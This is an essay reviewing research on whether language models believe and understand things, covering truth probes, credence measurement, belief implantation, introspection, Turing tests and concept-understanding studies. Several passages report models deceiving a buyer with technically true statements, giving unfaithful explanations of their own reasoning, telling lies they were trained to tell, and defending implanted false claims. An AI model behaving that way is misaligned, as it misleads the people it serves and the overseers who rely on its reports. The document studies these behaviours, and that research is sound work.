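Someone who finds these choices artificial might say that nothing here literally believes anything. Millière and Buckner describe a fictionalist position on which we may pretend that chatbots have beliefs, because this makes conversation easier, without claiming that they really do. This fits the way many users talk. But if the pretence leads to accurate predictions in new situations, the fictionalist should explain why. Readers can use a detective's beliefs to predict the end of a novel because an author arranged it, but nobody writes a chatbot's reply in advance.

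David Chalmers has proposed the term quasi-belief. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes it. The chatbot that warns against soapy sponges would quasi-believe that soap harms the pan, and people who disagree about consciousness or inner states could agree on that. The term is useful for this reason, but it doesn't settle what more real belief requires. An interpretationist would say that nothing more is required and the "quasi" is unnecessary. Chalmers also wants researchers to look inside models for what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which needn't share every feature of human belief and desire.

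van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a pragmatic approach. They say we attribute mental states to other people because it spares us the underlying biology and lets us predict what they will do. So they ask when it would be reasonable to treat language models in the same way, instead of whether models "really" understand. A difficulty is that what is useful depends on who is asking. A user may do well to treat a chatbot as believing what it says, while the engineer who is trying to stop it flattering people may not. Dennett avoids this by holding that the pattern is there whether or not anyone finds it useful.

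People are also quick to see minds where there are none. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a classic experiment in which viewers described moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another. It also discusses ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that answered by picking out key words, and proposes the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as we see faces in clouds. Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. The review objects that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

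The second objection is stronger. A person's accuracy can also decline over a long conversation, but an impression can last for hours and still be wrong. The review accepts that this doesn't make every attribution of a mental state mistaken. If we know that fluent text misleads us, we should rely less on how a conversation feels and more on whether our predictions come true, including predictions about unfamiliar situations. *Grokking the intentional stance* points out that predictions of this last kind require further assumptions about how the system works inside, so even an interpretationist has a practical reason to examine its inner workings.

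### When the system has a job to do

An interpreter has much more behaviour to predict in a coding agent than in a chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. Suppose an agent looks for a program's settings in one folder, finds it empty, searches elsewhere, and an hour later edits the right file without going back to the empty folder. The natural explanation is that it believes the settings are in the second place and wants to change them. Some mistakes also prevent the agent from reaching its goal, because code that doesn't work fails the test even if the user would like to hear that it works.

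Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is open, for three reasons. The agent gets its goals from the user's instructions, and it starts each session without memory of the last. Its behaviour also depends on a mixture of pretraining, later training and several sets of instructions, which may not give it a coherent set of desires.

The first reason seems weak, since an employee may want to finish a report only because her manager asked for it. The second shows at most that the agent's beliefs don't last, and someone with severe amnesia can still believe that it's raining. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. The third is more serious, because if the agent's goal changes whenever someone rewords an instruction, the interpreter faces the problem of the pan again.

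Work of this kind also helps answer an objection based on Grace Helton's claim that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence. The objection is that a model can't change its mind, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from what it reads during a session, as the agent does when it finds the folder empty. By Helton's standard, what the agent learned ten minutes ago could be a belief, even if the information stored in its weights isn't.

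Long tasks also change what we might count as the believer. Suppose the agent keeps notes on what it has found, and halfway through the job the developers replace its language model with another. If the new model reads the notes and carries on in the same way, the belief about the settings still explains what the agent does next. The belief would then belong to the whole agent, including its notes, rather than to either model.

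Such an agent could also take the test about soap. Suppose it runs a restaurant's ordering system, and the owner tells it that soap ruins cast iron. It might agree with her and then order washing-up liquid for the pans, though nothing in her instructions required it. If it kept doing so however she phrased her opinion, an interpretationist should judge what it believes by its orders rather than by its agreement.

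## How can a belief in a language model be measured?

An agent that orders supplies for a restaurant leaves a record that we can compare with what it says, but more often we have only a model's answers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives two reasons why we can't find out what a model believes just by asking it. Models sometimes state falsehoods with great conviction. A model can also answer a question about its beliefs by giving the kind of answer that its training favoured, without consulting any internal record of its views.

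Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for forecasts under a rule that makes honesty the most profitable policy. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who gives rain a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't, so they get the highest expected payment by stating the probability they really assign. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money anyway. Developers could reward good forecasts during training, but that might change the model's views instead of revealing them.

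Researchers have one advantage over economists because they can read and alter every number inside a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth. This would be a feature that distinguishes sentences the network treats as true from those it treats as false, and that the network uses to produce its output. A probe might be able to detect this feature.

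### Four conditions

A probe always gives some reading, so we need to know when that reading reflects a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as a belief. A representation can meet these conditions to different degrees.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe attributes to a model be mostly true on settled matters that the model should know. If a probe indicated that a model believed Paris was in Germany, while the model planned excellent trips around France, the probe's readings wouldn't help explain the model's success. A model can still have false beliefs, but an interpreter has to start somewhere, and it is sensible to start with settled questions, such as where Paris is, rather than contested ones, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

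Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to "Lima is in Peru" and 0.8 to "Lima is not in Peru". Exactly one of these sentences is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.7. Someone with both degrees of confidence would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Lima is in Peru, and 80 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't. They would spend $1.70 and be certain to get back only $1. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so 0.9 and 0.15 might be close enough, but a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.8 is not measuring degrees of belief. The readings should also stay the same when we replace "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup".

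Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work across different subjects. Suppose a network's activations are plotted as points in space, and the points for true sentences about cities lie to the right of those for false ones. If the reverse held for sentences about plants, a probe trained on cities would label true sentences about plants as false and false ones as true. Researchers want uniformity because they hope to use probes on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, though it wouldn't have a single representation of truth.

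The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers alter its activations so that a probe classifies "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend something else, perhaps the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found a representation that does not affect the answer.

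Levinstein and Herrmann show why use matters with a story about an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew makes accurate forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or buy shares based on them. A probe may likewise turn a model's information into forecasts that the model never makes, because the training procedure penalises the probe, not the model, for bad probabilities.

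It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses grammatical information. If researchers change a subject from plural to singular, they can expect a singular verb. The effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since a liar and an honest speaker both need true beliefs but use them to say different things.

### Probes that missed the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes using about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. Each probe was trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that they had found a general representation of truth. But the statements included hardly any negations, so the results didn't show whether the probes would work on negated statements too.

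Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, which Meta released in 2023, and then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three network layers they tried.

| Probe's training | Scientific facts, negated | Companies, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary statements, on other subjects | 37–41% correct | 43–56% correct |
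| Ordinary statements on all subjects, plus negated ones on the other subject in this table | 53–60% correct | 57–63% correct |

The probes had correctly classified 81–83% of the ordinary statements about scientific facts and 72–77% of those about companies. About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored only about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The probes trained only on ordinary statements scored between those two figures. Even the best probe trained on some negated sentences classified only about 60% of the negated facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in other sentences.

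They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that doesn't need anyone to label sentences as true or false. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's readings for the two, the training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises readings that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. The second term's penalty is 0.16 for readings of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. This pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model may be, so the method could reveal at most what a model believes, not how strongly.

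Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracy above 80%, mostly with other kinds of model. With LLaMA 30b and simple pairs of sentences, the probes achieved a very low penalty but were between 50% and 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Its readings were coherent in the required way, but they didn't measure belief. A probe for what most Westerners believe could meet the same coherence requirement.

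These results concern one old model and particular ways of training probes, and later work is more encouraging about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements could also work on negated and combined ones. Not every model had a consistent direction for truth, though, and more capable models did better. Uniformity remains a problem because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

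Another difficulty is that a model may have no view on whether a statement is true. A probe that can answer only "true" or "false" must still classify "There is an even number of stars in the Milky Way" as one or the other. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

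Many researchers want to use truth probes to catch models lying, but a model can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has been in an accident, and a chatbot working for the seller replies that the car passed its inspection last month. If the car did pass, a perfect truth probe will classify the reply as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way. To detect such deception, we would need to know what the model expected the buyer to conclude and whether it was aiming for that conclusion.

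A model can say something false without lying, as an actor does. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines detectors that mistake such role play for lying, as well as detectors that rely on accidental features of their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. That may be good engineering, but such a detector could work without measuring any belief.

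### Degrees of confidence

Researchers also try to measure how strongly a model believes something, which philosophers call its credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) object to three common methods. Their example is the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

One method is to ask the model how confident it is. Software picks the answer at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so even if the model has a credence, whether a single answer reports it correctly depends partly on chance.

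Another method is to ask many times and look at the spread of answers. This reduces the effect of chance, but the spread depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is temperature, T, which enters when the network turns its raw score for each token, x, into a probability:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Suppose a model can answer a question only "Yes" or "No", with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at 2, 67% and 33%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have changed an opinion stored in them. Keeling and Street think we can fix this problem by using the training temperature, which is usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the likeliest. But this wouldn't explain why the distribution of answers should match the model's confidence. If 70% of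 the people who write about a question answer yes, a model might answer yes 70% of the time because it has learned how often people disagree, not because it is 70% sure.

The third method reads the probabilities directly, without drawing any answers. Credences are about propositions, however, and a network gives probabilities to tokens. Imagine that someone asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and the first token of the reply has these probabilities:

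| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| Absolutely | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.05 |
| No | 0.08 |
| Probably | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.04 |

If we define the model's credence as the probability of "Yes", the credence is 0.55. But "yes", "Absolutely" and "Sure" give the same answer, and adding their probabilities raises the credence to 0.80. Some of the remaining probability belongs to tokens such as "triangle" that don't answer the question. If we count only tokens that affirm or deny, the credence is 0.80/0.88, or about 0.91. That leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. It's unclear how to include it, because the word itself expresses a degree of confidence in addition to the probability the network gives it. The figures may also change if the user instead asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

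Keeling and Street show that no simple formula converts a model's output probabilities into credences, but those probabilities can still be evidence. If a model gave almost all the probability to affirmative answers however we worded the question, that would be some evidence that it was confident. Keeling and Street also doubt that models have been shown to have credences at all. A probe that predicts truth better than chance shows that the activations carry information about truth, but the state carrying it might not be belief-like. In principle it could be a desire, if the model happened to want mostly things that were true.

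### Logging thoughts

A useful measurement would have to distinguish belief from desire. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should aim to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when the complete proposition is known, the system might believe it, want it to be true or only be supposing it.

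Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. A thought log would list a system's most important attitudes over time, based on the facts about its computations and perhaps its surroundings. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers would also like a log to record the reasons for each attitude.

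Existing methods each supply part of this:

- Researchers can find activations that matter for one fact and edit them. After one such edit, a model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also requires someone to choose each fact in advance.
- Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, without anyone listing them beforehand. They are much better at finding concepts than propositions.
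- Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained probes to pick out names and countries and to work out which belonged together. The probes could then report that, according to a passage, Greg lived in Italy. They covered only a narrow set of propositions.

None of these methods offers an obvious way to identify goals. Some models write out their reasoning, which may mention goals but can be inaccurate or incomplete.

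Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by including states that don't require a mind. In this generalised sense, even a thermostat has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. Including such states is reasonable for an engineer who wants to predict what a system will do, but it means that a successful log wouldn't by itself show that the system had beliefs in the ordinary sense. Chalmers treats the question of ordinary beliefs as a further project, to which the same methods might contribute.

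### Facts that researchers put there

A measure of belief is hard to test if nobody knows what the model believes. Researchers can partly get around this by giving the model a new belief and seeing how far that belief spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. These included plausible claims, such as that a golfer had turned down an offer in 2022, and plainly false ones, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

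They compared three methods. They could state the claim in a persuasive prompt, edit the parts of the network associated with it, or train the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the claim where nobody had mentioned it. A model that believed people bake cakes at 450°F, instead of 350°F, should write different software for a smart oven, recommend different safety rules for a commercial kitchen and make a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Both prompting and training on documents often had these effects, while editing mostly failed. (Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers left out those that were ambiguous.)

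The researchers next challenged the implanted claims in three ways. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second language model argue against it over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it. Some of the trained models tried to persuade the second model, citing details from the invented documents. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, the implanted claims also persisted when the researchers let the model reason for longer.

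The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish such claims from what the model had learned in its original training. The model's internal representations of more plausible implanted claims were much like those of genuine knowledge.

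*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two successful methods. The researchers trained a model on documents about many false claims, stating the relevant claim before each document, so that the model would later accept a claim placed in its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the claim when someone challenged it over several turns.

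Slocum and colleagues say that implanted claims can behave like genuine beliefs. The experiments on cakes support this, since the implanted claims affected the model's answers about ovens and maintenance budgets, which are some way from what the documents discussed. Resistance to argument is harder to interpret. If a belief has to respond to strong evidence, as some philosophers think, then a model that maintains a claim against every objection may not believe it. The best test is to compare the implanted claim with a true one that the same model learned in the ordinary way. If the model believes the implanted claim, it should give up either claim about as readily when given equally good evidence against it.

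### Can a model report its own states?

In the last stage of Sellars's story about Jones, people credit Dick with privileged access because he can report his thoughts fairly reliably without watching his own behaviour. A language model's reports are fluent from the start, so we have to check separately whether they are reliable.

Models' explanations of themselves often fail this check. Chalmers cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models often gave false reasons for their answers. In one test, the right answer to every example in the prompt was option A. This made the models more likely to choose A for the next question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Similarly, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the total and another computed the last digit. When asked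 how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Models do better when they judge whether their own statements are true. Researchers at Anthropic asked models to classify what they had said as truthful or not, including lies they had been trained to tell. The models scored 0.82, which is the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen lie as less likely to be truthful than a randomly chosen truthful statement. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect classification would score 1. The researchers' best method, which used a model with extra training in honesty, raised the score only to 0.88. But a model might do this well by checking the statement against information it has about the subject, as it could with anyone else's statement, rather than by reporting on its own state.

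Jack Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing Dick's ability. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added the pattern to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes the model said that it did, and that the thought had to do with loudness or shouting. It said so before the pattern had affected anything it had written, so it couldn't have been judging its state from its behaviour, as Dick did before his training.

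Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, identified the injected concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best injection strength and position. The models usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made their output confused. They rarely reported an injected thought when there was none, so a positive report was some evidence of an injection. But by Jones's standard, someone who missed four out of five of their own thoughts would not yet have privileged access. The experiment also concerned concepts that the researcher had inserted, and noticing that something about shouting has appeared takes much less self-knowledge than knowing whether one believes that soap ruins cast iron.

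### What would a successful measurement establish?

If researchers found a state in the restaurant's agent that met all four conditions and marked "Soap is safe for cast iron" as true, they could change that state and watch the agent stop ordering washing-up liquid for the pans.

A philosopher like Fodor, who takes a belief to be an internal representation with the right effects, would consider this close to finding the belief itself. Researchers would still have to show that the state was about soap and not just about sentences containing "soap", which the four conditions don't settle. Goldstein and Levinstein would also want the agent to have stable dispositions to act, which one successful intervention wouldn't establish. If a thorough search found no such state, these philosophers would have a reason to deny that the agent believed anything about soap, even if its orders were sensible.

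An interpretationist would say the same discovery explains why the agent's behaviour forms a pattern. It would also make us more confident in predicting what the agent would do in unfamiliar situations. But on this view the pattern is what makes the agent a believer, so failing to find the state wouldn't show that the agent had no belief.

The two views can also disagree about what a model believes. The model with the false law of gravity used the law in calculations but rejected it in criticism. If its activations marked the law as false throughout, someone like Fodor could say that the model never believed the law and had only learned to calculate with it. An interpretationist would have to weigh the calculations against the criticism, and might conclude that there is no definite answer about what the model believes about gravity.

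## What separates understanding from giving correct answers?

The model that calculated with a false law of gravity but rejected the same law when critiquing it would be hard to grade in physics, because some of its answers suggest that it understands gravity and others suggest that it doesn't. Teachers have a similar problem with pupils who may have memorized the right answers, and one solution is to question them in person. The British mathematician Alan Turing had this practice in mind in 1950, when he proposed testing machines by conversation.

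### Turing's game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game. As Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now use, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

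Turing pointed out that examiners already use conversation to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

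In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human across 1,023 games.

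| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the person significantly more often than the real people it played against. In another 396 fifteen-minute games, again with the persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the person 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

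Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. Following Turing's original question, they also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, in which interrogators were right only 16 times. They suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. However, they found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and fifteen minutes is about the average length of their own games with the machine. The model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in at most two sentences, and seldom to ask questions, which is very different from playing a young person who uses slang.

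### Why passing shows so little

Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt an introverted persona and use slang doubled its success rate in the Turing test. Those instructions probably didn't double its understanding, so the test must also measure something else. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most didn't examine the machine as Turing had imagined. They often judged ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to be human because it was ruder than they expected a machine to be.

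A machine can fail the Turing test by knowing too much. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged someone to be human for *not* knowing something. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's statement about the study, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

A model could have the social skill to pass the Turing test and still understand little about poetry or physics. Jones and Bergen reply to critics that superficial tricks alone aren't enough to pass, because a machine has to seem more human than half the people it plays against. That may be true, but an examiner who wanted to know what the model understood about physics would ask about physics, and wouldn't care whether the answers sounded human.

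### What is it to understand the seasons?

Summer is warmer because the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for part of the year. Philosophers disagree about what someone needs, beyond believing this explanation, to understand it.

One answer is that understanding involves a set of abilities. Alison Hills, for example, says that people who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Someone who understands why the Earth has seasons can work out that Australia has its summer in December, and that a planet with an upright axis and a circular orbit would have no seasons. An examiner can test these abilities directly by asking questions, although nobody can ask every relevant one. But Blockhead, a hypothetical machine, could pass such a test by storing all the right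 replies.

Another answer is that understanding the seasons requires an internal model whose parts stand for the sun, the Earth and the tilt, and change together as the real things do. On this account, good answers are only evidence of understanding, and researchers have to look inside the system to confirm it, as they did with the board positions in Othello-GPT. The account also allows for someone who has a good model of the seasons but can't put it into words.

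Many philosophers say that understanding is a grasp of why something is so. A pupil who has memorised the hours of daylight in every city on every date can answer many questions without knowing that the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the hours vary. Teaching the pupil to say "because of the tilt" adds little understanding if they can't connect the tilt with the figures. Behaviour and internal workings both matter when we test an artificial system for this kind of understanding. We can ask the system how the hours would change if the tilt were greater, then inspect whether its answer depends on a state that represents the tilt or on a stored sentence about it.

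Finally, someone might say that understanding is something we experience, as when an explanation suddenly makes sense. We can't currently tell from a machine's behaviour or internal workings whether it has such experiences. A model could have learned to print "Now I get it" from people who had understood something, and there is no agreed theory of which internal processes are conscious. The feeling is also unreliable in people. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things like zips and flush toilets. After trying to explain step by step how these worked, people rated their understanding lower. So feeling that you understand something isn't enough for understanding it. A defender could say that understanding requires the thought about the tilt to be conscious, not a feeling of success, but that needs the kind of argument phenomenal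 intentionality theorists give about thought in general.

### Defining a rhyme scheme and getting it wrong

Any account on which understanding requires certain abilities has to deal with a system that shows some of them but lacks others we would expect to go with them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

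They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions, S, that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

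A model can pass a test that would prove understanding in a person and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it answers that the word doesn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked only at concepts that a model had defined correctly:

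- When the models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. They were therefore wrong a little over a quarter of the time.
- When they had to produce an example that met certain constraints, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit something so that it became an example, or stopped being one, they also failed 40% of the time.

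When producing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong least often (23%) and Qwen2-VL most often (62%). DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was wrong on 52% of the editing tasks, and no other model was wrong more often. The remaining models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025. No results from the same test seem to have been published for models released in 2026, so we can't infer from these figures how often current models fail in this way.

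### Are these failures of understanding?

The most obvious gap in the study is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that their examples include mistakes no person who understood the concept would make. But a selection of striking mistakes doesn't show how often people would fail overall. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint, although it doubts that people would be wrong 20–30% of the time. (That range comes from halving all three failure rates. Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the one for recognising examples.)

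Success on some of the tasks also depends on more than understanding the concept. Models receive tokens rather than sounds. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which doesn't help a model count the syllables. A model may therefore fail to write a haiku for much the same reason that a person deaf since birth may struggle to judge rhymes despite knowing what a rhyme is. For the psychology tasks, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable people might disagree about whether some of the posts show a particular bias. Neither objection applies to the game theory tasks, where the concepts have exact definitions and the models still made mistakes.

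The formal definition has a more basic problem. If f has to match f* for every possible example, a single wrong answer shows misunderstanding, and nobody would count as understanding long division, because everyone sometimes gets it wrong. Cognitive scientists avoid this by distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly can still add. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to both success and failure in models. A model may succeed without the competence being tested, because it met the test in training or because some superficial pattern happens to go with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to that competence.

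In their second experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues had models answer a question correctly, invent related questions, answer those, and then grade their own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then invented a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count any such disagreement as a misunderstanding, either in answering or in grading. Many people who know what a second cousin is would also get that question wrong, and we would call their mistake a slip rather than a misunderstanding.

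Their claim that the models' concepts are incoherent is also too general. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then separately asked the same model which it was. Seven of the nine models contradicted themselves in fewer than 10% of cases, and o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly as often. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely contradicted itself, but it was wrong about more than a quarter of the examples supplied by people. That looks more like a consistent mistake about the concept, or an inability to handle difficult examples, than like two conflicting ideas of the concept.

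### People fail too

Defenders of language models often point out that people also give correct answers without understanding. In a 1987 film about science teaching, interviewers asked 23 Harvard students, graduates and staff to explain the seasons or the phases of the moon, and 21 got it wrong. Several said summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the sun. Physics teachers have also found that students who can solve the standard exam problems often believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving.

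These cases show that exams are less reliable for people than Mancoridis and colleagues assume, but not that the models understand, because the Harvard graduates didn't understand the seasons. The comparison supports a model's claim to understanding only where we would still say that the person understands, as with the tired accountant. Such people usually find their mistakes when they check, and make fewer with more time or a pencil and paper.

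The Harvard mistakes also fit the claim that people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun should expect Australia to have summer in July, and a teacher can use that expectation to correct them. GPT-4o's mistakes about rhyme are much harder to predict, because it can explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own failure to follow it.

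We can test whether a model's mistakes are slips by changing details that shouldn't matter to someone who understands. Keller and Eisenmann describe several such tests, which use stories about false beliefs. GPT-4 did as well as people on published stories, which may have been in its training data. On an entirely new set of tasks written by other researchers, it did better than chance but scored about ten percentage points below people. It could also pass the original version of a harder task, about what one character thinks another believes, but didn't always pass reworded versions. This pattern suggests that GPT-4 had a real ability, but a narrower one than the published tests implied.

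### When a rule and a shortcut work side by side

Looking inside a network can show whether a success came from a shortcut. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such evidence supports three grades of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding means connecting the many ways in which one thing can appear. The feature in Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs is the sort of evidence they have in mind.
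- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track as the facts change, as Othello-GPT keeps track of the discs.
- Principled understanding means finding a compact rule that connects many facts, so that the system no longer has to store each one.

The clearest example of a system learning a principle is a small network that learned arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using only 30% of the possible pairs. At first it got only those pairs right. After much longer training it also got nearly all the others right, and the researchers found that it treated numbers as positions around a circle, like hours on a 113-hour clock. The network applies a rule almost perfectly but can't state it, which is the reverse of GPT-4o with its rhyme scheme.

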